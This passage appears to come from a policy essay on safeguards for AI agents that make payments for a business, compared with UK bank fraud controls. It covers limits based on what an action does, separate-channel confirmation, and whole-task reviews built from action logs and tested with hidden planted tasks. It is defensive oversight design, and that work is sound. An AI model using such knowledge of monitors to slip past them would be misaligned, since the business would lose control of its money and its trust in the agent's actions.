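A company should base its limits on what an action does, whichever tool the agent uses. If sending £4,200 to a new account requires a hold, the same hold should apply to a bank transfer, a card payment and a purchase through a supplier's website. Sending the supplier ledger to a stranger should require the same permission whether the agent emails the file or uploads it.

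Equal coverage still allows some actions, such as routine card purchases from a known shop, to pass without a prompt. But the software should apply its strictest check to any tool it doesn't recognise until someone has worked out what the tool can do. Otherwise every new tool creates a gap, which the company may discover only after a loss.

British banks haven't properly tried this, because their duty to refund victims depends on the type of payment. The growth in international losses warns of what may happen, but it is weak evidence for the reasons above. Some banks strictly limit crypto payments, which considerably inconveniences honest customers. Closing only the routes that agents don't need, as recommended earlier, avoids much of that inconvenience. For example, blocking crypto purchases and foreign transfers inconveniences no one if the bookkeeper's agent has never had a good reason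 to make them.

### Confirming through a separate channel

If an attacker has deceived the user, another prompt on the same screen is unlikely to help. The user needs information from a source the attacker doesn't control, or the decision has to go to someone the attacker hasn't reached.

Banks have tried both. The app feature described earlier, which shows customers whether their bank is really calling, gives them a fact that the criminal on the phone can't change. The bank credits it with part of a fall of more than 70% in reports of impersonation. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, since cases in which criminals posed as bank staff or police fell by 43% across UK Finance's members between 2023 and 2025.

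The roofing case shows the other method. Under the Banking Protocol, branch staff can call the police if they suspect a scam. The police then speak to the customer and may find the criminal nearby. Staff made 12,034 emergency calls in 2025, and UK Finance says the scheme prevented losses of £58.8m, or about £4,900 per call. The saving may be smaller if some customers later paid the criminals in another way. The method suits a branch better than an app because it needs a trained person who can see the customer.

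For an agent, the equivalent is a call to the supplier on a number from the ledger, or approval by a colleague who hasn't already read the invoice or spoken to the sender. That colleague should then see the original evidence. If the bookkeeper only tells the finance director that she has checked the new account, the director is relying on her check and could approve the same mistake.

### Reviewing the whole task

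A running total catches harm that software can add up, but some tasks become harmful only when different actions combine. A reviewer that checks one step at a time could approve both creating a supplier record and paying a bill, because each is ordinary on its own. But if the bookkeeper asked the agent only to pay the printing firm, the agent has no reason to create a new supplier.

A second review should therefore compare everything the agent has done with the original request. It could run before the first action that affects someone outside the company, and again after every 50 tool calls in a long job. The reviewer should work from the software's record of the actions, not the agent's summary. The company should also review related jobs together, at least once a day, in case the steps are spread over several agents.

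The closest practice at banks is a conversation with the customer about the story behind a payment. A specialist who asks how the customer met the seller and what the seller has promised may discover a scam that no single payment would reveal. One large bank spent £3.6m on more staff and higher job grades for this work, which raised its capacity to prevent scams by 42%. It also bought software that looks for payments out of character for the customer. The share of attempted scam losses that the bank detects before the payment is complete has risen from about 37% in 2021 to 53%.

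The bank made both changes over the same period, so we can't tell from its figures how much the conversations contributed. Even with better software and more specialists, the bank fails to detect nearly half of the money at risk. These reviews are also too expensive to carry out for every payment. One firm described prevention as "almost non-existent" for small, one-off purchases, because alerts on them could overwhelm its staff.

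An automated reviewer can examine whole tasks much more cheaply than people can, so a company can have people review only the ones that look wrong. To find out whether the second review is worth running, the company can plant test tasks in which every step is acceptable and only the combination is harmful, then count how many each review catches. It should write new test tasks regularly and hide some from the people who maintain the reviewer.
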